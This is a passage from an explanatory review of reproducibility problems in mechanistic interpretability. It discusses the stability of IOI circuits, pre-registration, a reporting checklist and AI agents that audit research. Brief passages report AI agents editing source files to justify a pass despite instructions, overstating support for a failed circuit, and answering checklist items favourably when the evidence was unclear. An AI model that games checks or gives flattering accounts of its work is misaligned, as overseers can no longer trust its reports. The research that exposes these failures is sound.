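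Repeating a test from its written description can expose problems that rerunning the original code would miss. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) describes a study in which an AI research agent reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. A second agent followed the written instructions and got 0.72. The report did not mention that the original code had used only the first 20 examples. Rerunning that code would have given 0.66 again.

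### One model, one task and 15,840 combinations of settings

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much a circuit can depend on choices that a report might leave out. Mahale kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (IOI) fixed and varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent researcher could defend any combination. Mahale planned 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the rest no circuit met the threshold.

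The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.04. Only 1% of pairs exceeded 0.8, the minimum Méloux and colleagues proposed for calling a circuit stable.

This is partly because the circuits differ in size. The two most common sizes were 10 and 10,000 edges, and even when the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one, their Jaccard index is only 0.001. About four-fifths of the pairs compare circuits of different sizes, and none of these pairs can have an index above 0.5, because each size in the study is at least double the one below it.

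Mahale also wanted to know whether the differences would change what someone wrote about the model. A short program, the claim map, turns each circuit into a statement. For a person overseeing the system, the statement gives the part of the model where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale used fixed code instead of a language model so that the same circuit always produces the same statement. The flip rate is the probability that two combinations of settings lead to different statements:

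$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of combinations that lead to statement $c$, and $N$ is 7,561. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common one, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of combinations, and "late layers, sparse" came from 28.5%. Mahale regards these two as contradictory, but both could be true if a small circuit in late layers is part of a large one that is mostly in early layers.

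The table shows how often the statements still differ if everyone agrees on one setting.

| What everyone agrees on | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

Standardising the metric helps most, but it still leaves 59.4% disagreement. Circuit size matters much more, though it is a result of the search and not one of the seven settings. Among circuits of equal size, more than a quarter of pairs from the searches still give different statements, compared with 42.3% of pairs of random circuits, so the circuits from the searches carry information.

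For a claim of sufficiency, these numbers probably overstate the problem, because many of the circuits aren't sufficient. A third of them have only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts, which is what guessing between two names would give. They passed the filter because just over half of the surviving combinations used comprehensiveness, which scores a circuit by how much damage ablating it does. Filtering discarded 0.3% of the combinations that used comprehensiveness and 77.9% of those that used sufficiency. The 877 combinations that passed on sufficiency would be a fairer sample.

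If the circuits had different edges but did the same thing, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale also found almost no agreement beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is unsurprising for circuits that guess, but kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including the largest, where accuracy reached 95%, so even the accurate circuits made their few mistakes on different prompts.

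### A rule for filing circuits as evidence

Mahale's motive was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. This has to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The Act doesn't mention circuits, but a company might want to cite one, and Mahale proposes a rule for when it may. The company lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each, and publishes its claim map. It then runs the combinations and finds the share that lead to the most common statement. The claim is fileable at tolerance $\alpha$ if

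$$\max_c \frac{n_c}{N} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Mahale registered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, so even under the loosest, at least 80% of combinations have to agree. Agreement was 41.1% for the IOI statements and 72.9% for an even coarser claim map, which offers a person affected by a decision only two possible statements.

The rule is practical because a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But the company chooses both the list of settings and the claim map, and either can make the test easier. A map that always returned "the behaviour involves attention heads" would score 100%. The result also depends on how many options of each kind the list contains, since ten similar ablations get ten times the weight of one. And if every method shares a flaw, they may all agree on a wrong statement.

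The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale had registered a second study, on Pythia-160M, but had not yet run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

Mahale pre-registered the study by publishing the plan as a timestamped commit in a public code repository before seeing the results. The plan included the claim map and the pass marks. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome. A separate file lists every later deviation from the plan and whether Mahale decided on it before or after seeing the affected result.

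Pre-registration stops researchers from moving the pass mark, but it doesn't guarantee that the planned measurement is good. In Mahale's planned comparison, the circuits found by search looked less stable than random circuits (a flip rate of 73.2%, against 67.7%), but they looked more stable when circuit size was held fixed. Mahale reported both results and warned against relying on the first.

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) argues that pre-registration is easy when there is only one analysis to run, as with forensic DNA evidence, and cites the US rules for drug trials as a precedent. Pre-registration is less suited to deployed models that companies continually update, because the goals and measurements may change too. For those models, the paper recommends keeping dated versions. A sufficiency test on a fixed model is closer to the DNA case.

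In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a three-stage procedure: predict how unseen models will behave, intervene on the supposed mechanism, then check whether the claim holds in new conditions without retuning anything. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their pre-registered thresholds. The experiments used small recurrent networks, so they don't show how often claims about language-model circuits would fail.

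A researcher can explore freely while searching for a circuit, then register the test plan just before scoring the test prompts. The plan needs to include the full claim, the range of scores that counts as a pass, the test prompts or the code that generates them, and the controls.

### What to report

Each item on this list prevents a particular failure.

1. **Model revision and weight processing.** Without these, two people may ablate different networks under the same name. Model files can change, and some libraries rearrange the weights when loading them. TransformerLens, which many circuit researchers use, by default moves a constant out of each attention head's output. The full model's predictions stay the same, but zero-ablating a head then removes something different.
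2. **Prompt generator, seeds and splits.** Without these, others may test a different behaviour, as the three baselines for IOI suggest. It is safer to publish the prompts too, because a seed can give different prompts under another software version. The split shows whether any test prompts also served in the search.
3. **The circuit as a machine-readable list.** Otherwise, readers have to reconstruct it from a figure and may get it wrong. A node needs its layer, head number and token position. An edge needs its sender, its receiver and, for an attention head, whether it feeds the query, key or value.
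4. **All six ablation choices.** If one is missing, readers may compare scores from different tests.
5. **The reference prompts and their number.** The same circuit can score differently with averages over seven prompts and over a hundred.
6. **The metric's formula and the order of averaging.** The word "faithfulness" isn't enough. Wang and colleagues give their naive circuit a faithfulness score of 0.1, which is excellent by their definition. On the 0-to-1 scale that most researchers now use, 0.1 would be close to total failure.
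7. **Raw scores for the full model, the empty circuit and the circuit.** With only a percentage, readers can't apply a different normalisation or see whether the denominator was close to zero.
8. **The spread over prompts.** An average can hide prompts on which the circuit fails. A file with the three raw scores for every prompt lets readers compute any average, interval or worst case themselves.
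9. **Controls.** A high score means little if most circuits of that size would match it. The report should give the number of random or rival circuits and how the researcher built them.
10. **Every configuration tried.** Otherwise, the best of fifty attempts looks like a single result. The list should include runs that crashed or produced no circuit. If Mahale had described only the surviving circuits, nobody could have seen how unevenly the metrics discarded them.
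11. **Criteria fixed in advance, with a date.** Without a date, readers can't tell whether the researcher chose the pass mark to fit the score.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* is an example of fuller reporting. It lists its 30 random seeds and uses the same prompts, including 100 reference prompts, for edited and discovered circuits. Everything ran in a fixed software container, and the paper states which IOI template it used.

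### The list filled in for the IOI circuit

| Item | What the original paper gives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Revision and weight processing |
| Prompts | 15 templates in two name orders, 100 first names, places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words | Seeds and splits |
| Circuit | 26 heads in seven groups, with the token positions where they act | A machine-readable list |
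| Ablation | Clean prompts; mean ablation of the complement, with heads as nodes at specific positions | Nothing |
| Reference prompts | ABC prompts, averaged within each template | Their number (about seven per template, according to Miller and colleagues) |
| Metric | Absolute gap between the average logit differences | Nothing |
| Raw scores | 3.56 for the full model, 3.10 for the circuit | The empty circuit |
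| Spread over prompts | None for the circuit's score | The spread and the worst cases |
| Controls | One naive circuit | Random circuits of the same size |
| Configurations tried | A remark that zero ablation gave noisy results | The number of other circuits and settings |
| Criteria | Definitions of faithfulness, completeness and minimality | Pass marks and when they were set |

Wang and colleagues also released their code, which may provide some of these missing details to anyone who can still run it, but someone working from the text alone would have to guess them.

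Later papers give different sizes for the IOI circuit. One audit of the field describes the IOI experiment as patching 10 heads. A study of AI agents lists 18 heads in six groups, apparently the original circuit without its eight backup name movers. A score for "the IOI circuit" could therefore refer to different sets of heads.

Raw scores also help to explain disagreements. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* gives the 26 heads a normalised faithfulness of 0.956 under mean ablation, compared with the original 87%. Since the 87% does not subtract the empty circuit's score, that might seem to explain the gap. But to turn 3.10 and 3.56 into 0.956, the empty circuit would have to score $e$, where

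$$\frac{3.10 - e}{3.56 - e} = 0.956, \qquad e \approx -6.9$$

An empty circuit would have to give the wrong name a logit nearly 7 higher than the correct name's, which is implausible because it has no information about the names. The two tests must differ in some other way, perhaps in their prompts or reference sets.

### Agents that rerun the code

Few reviewers have time to check all this. In the study by Bai and colleagues, human experts took an average of 2.2 hours to check each piece of research. The researchers built MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Code, to do the same checks. The agents read the plan, code and report, rerun the experiments, and compare the results with the conclusions. This usually takes them under 30 minutes for research by other agents and about an hour for research by people.

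Bai and colleagues tried this on 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents produced 20 of them, half by repeating published studies and half by working on open questions, and people wrote the other ten. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, plus 51 that the experts missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks, but agreement fell to about 45% when it could not see the code or could not run it.

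In the repeat of the IOI study, the research agent concluded that its results strongly supported the circuit, although the circuit had kept −4.2% of the logit difference, meaning that it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. In another repeated study, ablating the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components.

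More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but a project could fail even if its results were correct. The checks also cover repetitive code and errors that the research agent fixed a few steps later, and a failure in any one of three runs counted. The human experts also found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In one case, the report presented a neuron's effect on a single translation task as if it applied to the whole study.

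The agents themselves need supervision, because in early runs they sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. The human comparison is also limited, since only one expert checked each project and all three experts co-wrote the paper.

### Published circuits as a yardstick for agents

A natural way to test an interpretability agent is to see whether it reaches the same conclusions as a published study. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this on six circuits. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 each circuit's components and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could patch activations, look at attention patterns and write new prompts. A second language model then compared its explanations with the published ones. The agent looked competitive with human experts, but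 so did a simpler system that was given a fixed set of results and answered in one step.

Haklay and colleagues found several reasons not to trust a comparison between an agent's explanation and the published one. The published explanation may be wrong or incomplete. For example, researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The comparison also ignores how the agent reached its answer, so a lucky guess gets as much credit as a careful investigation.

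Memory is a bigger problem for IOI, because Claude could list the circuit's heads and their roles when asked, without running any experiments. It never mentioned recognising the task while analysing the heads, so the researchers could easily have missed this. To check whether Claude used its experimental results at all, they mixed the results with shuffled values. Performance fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled. Claude therefore did not rely on memory alone, but memory may have helped it when less of the mixture was shuffled. IOI is now a poor test of whether an agent can repeat a study from its written description, and a circuit published after the model's training would be a better test.

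Haklay and colleagues suggest a way to measure how well an explanation groups heads without comparing it to a published grouping. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. They swap the weights that control where each head attends and, separately, those that control what it copies. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published IOI groups scored 0.21 and random groups −0.28. Groupings that scored higher also tended to match the published ones for IOI in GPT-2 small (a rank correlation of 0.74), but not for IOI in Pythia-160M (0.03). The measure doesn't test whether the heads are sufficient.

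### Stating the assumptions

A report can list every setting and still omit the assumptions that connect the experiment to its conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for these assumptions in ten interpretability papers, including the IOI paper. Six discussed them in part, four did not discuss them at all, and none had a section that set them out. Lin and Liu also report that none of 30 papers in a larger sample had such a section, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, so they could not have found one in the main text.

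Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. Authors should test each main assumption, show how the results change if it fails, or say what evidence would count against it. They should also discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions of the IOI paper: the circuit contains every pathway that does the task, patching does not activate parallel pathways, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. They write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the second. That seems unfair, since Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, tested for missing components and reported the large gaps they found.

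A claim of sufficiency alone doesn't need the first assumption, but it does require that the replacement values contain no clue to the right answer and that the test prompts are representative of the behaviour. A report could state these assumptions in two sentences.

### A shared format

Many discovery methods come with their own code repository, file format and built-in choice of ablation. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this makes results hard to reproduce or compare. Their library, CircuitKIT, gives 13 discovery methods a common interface. Each method saves its result in the same file format, which records the task, the model, the method and its settings, the level of detail (nodes or neurons) and a score for every component. Researchers can also specify the whole run in a configuration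 file and share it.

CircuitKIT runs six kinds of test on any circuit in this format, including ablation with several replacement values and comparison with random circuits of equal size. It keeps the sign of negative scores. When the full model barely differs from the baseline, it marks the normalised score as invalid instead of printing a huge number.

The shared file covers only the part of the reporting list that describes the search, so the researcher still has to publish the test prompts, reference prompts and per-prompt scores. Seth and colleagues have tested six of the 13 methods on several model families, but the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2.

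Sharing a tool also spreads its mistakes. The search objective that crashed in Mahale's study was part of AutoCircuit, the library from Miller and colleagues. A crash is easy to notice, but an error that silently changed the scores would affect everyone who used the library, and rerunning their code would reproduce the wrong numbers. An important test is therefore worth having someone rebuild with different software.

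### Common guidelines and false assurance

Lan and colleagues argue that the field needs common guidelines for auditing experiments. Their main example is research on small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations of how these networks work. A third found that both explanations were partly right but could not be compared because the two papers used different methods. A reader deciding whether to rely on either explanation could not have learned this from the first two papers.

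Lan and colleagues propose starting with minimal guidelines that researchers can revise as they learn more. They point to a precedent in biology, where the MIAME standard has specified since 2001 what researchers must report about experiments that measure gene activity. To support these guidelines, they propose a public platform for results too small for a paper, which are currently easy to miss. For instance, one researcher retested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the logit difference, but reported this in a comment on a LessWrong post.

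Some researchers object that it is too early for standards, or that standards would discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should cover only what an experiment needs, and that the community should drop any guideline it can't justify. Their reply is easier to defend for reporting than for methods, because asking researchers to state which ablation they used doesn't stop them from inventing a new one.

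More seriously, a completed checklist may make weak work look rigorous. Lan and colleagues warn about this themselves, and want guidelines to be one consideration among many. Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate. Bai and colleagues found that yes-or-no items work badly when the evidence is mixed, and that their agents tended to answer favourably in unclear cases.

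A checklist would be more useful if it required values instead of ticks. "Reference set described: yes" could apply to almost any experiment, but from "seven ABC prompts per template" a reader can see why the score might rise with a larger set. Even a fully completed checklist can describe a circuit that passes only because the replacement values leak the answer, and detecting that requires a different test.
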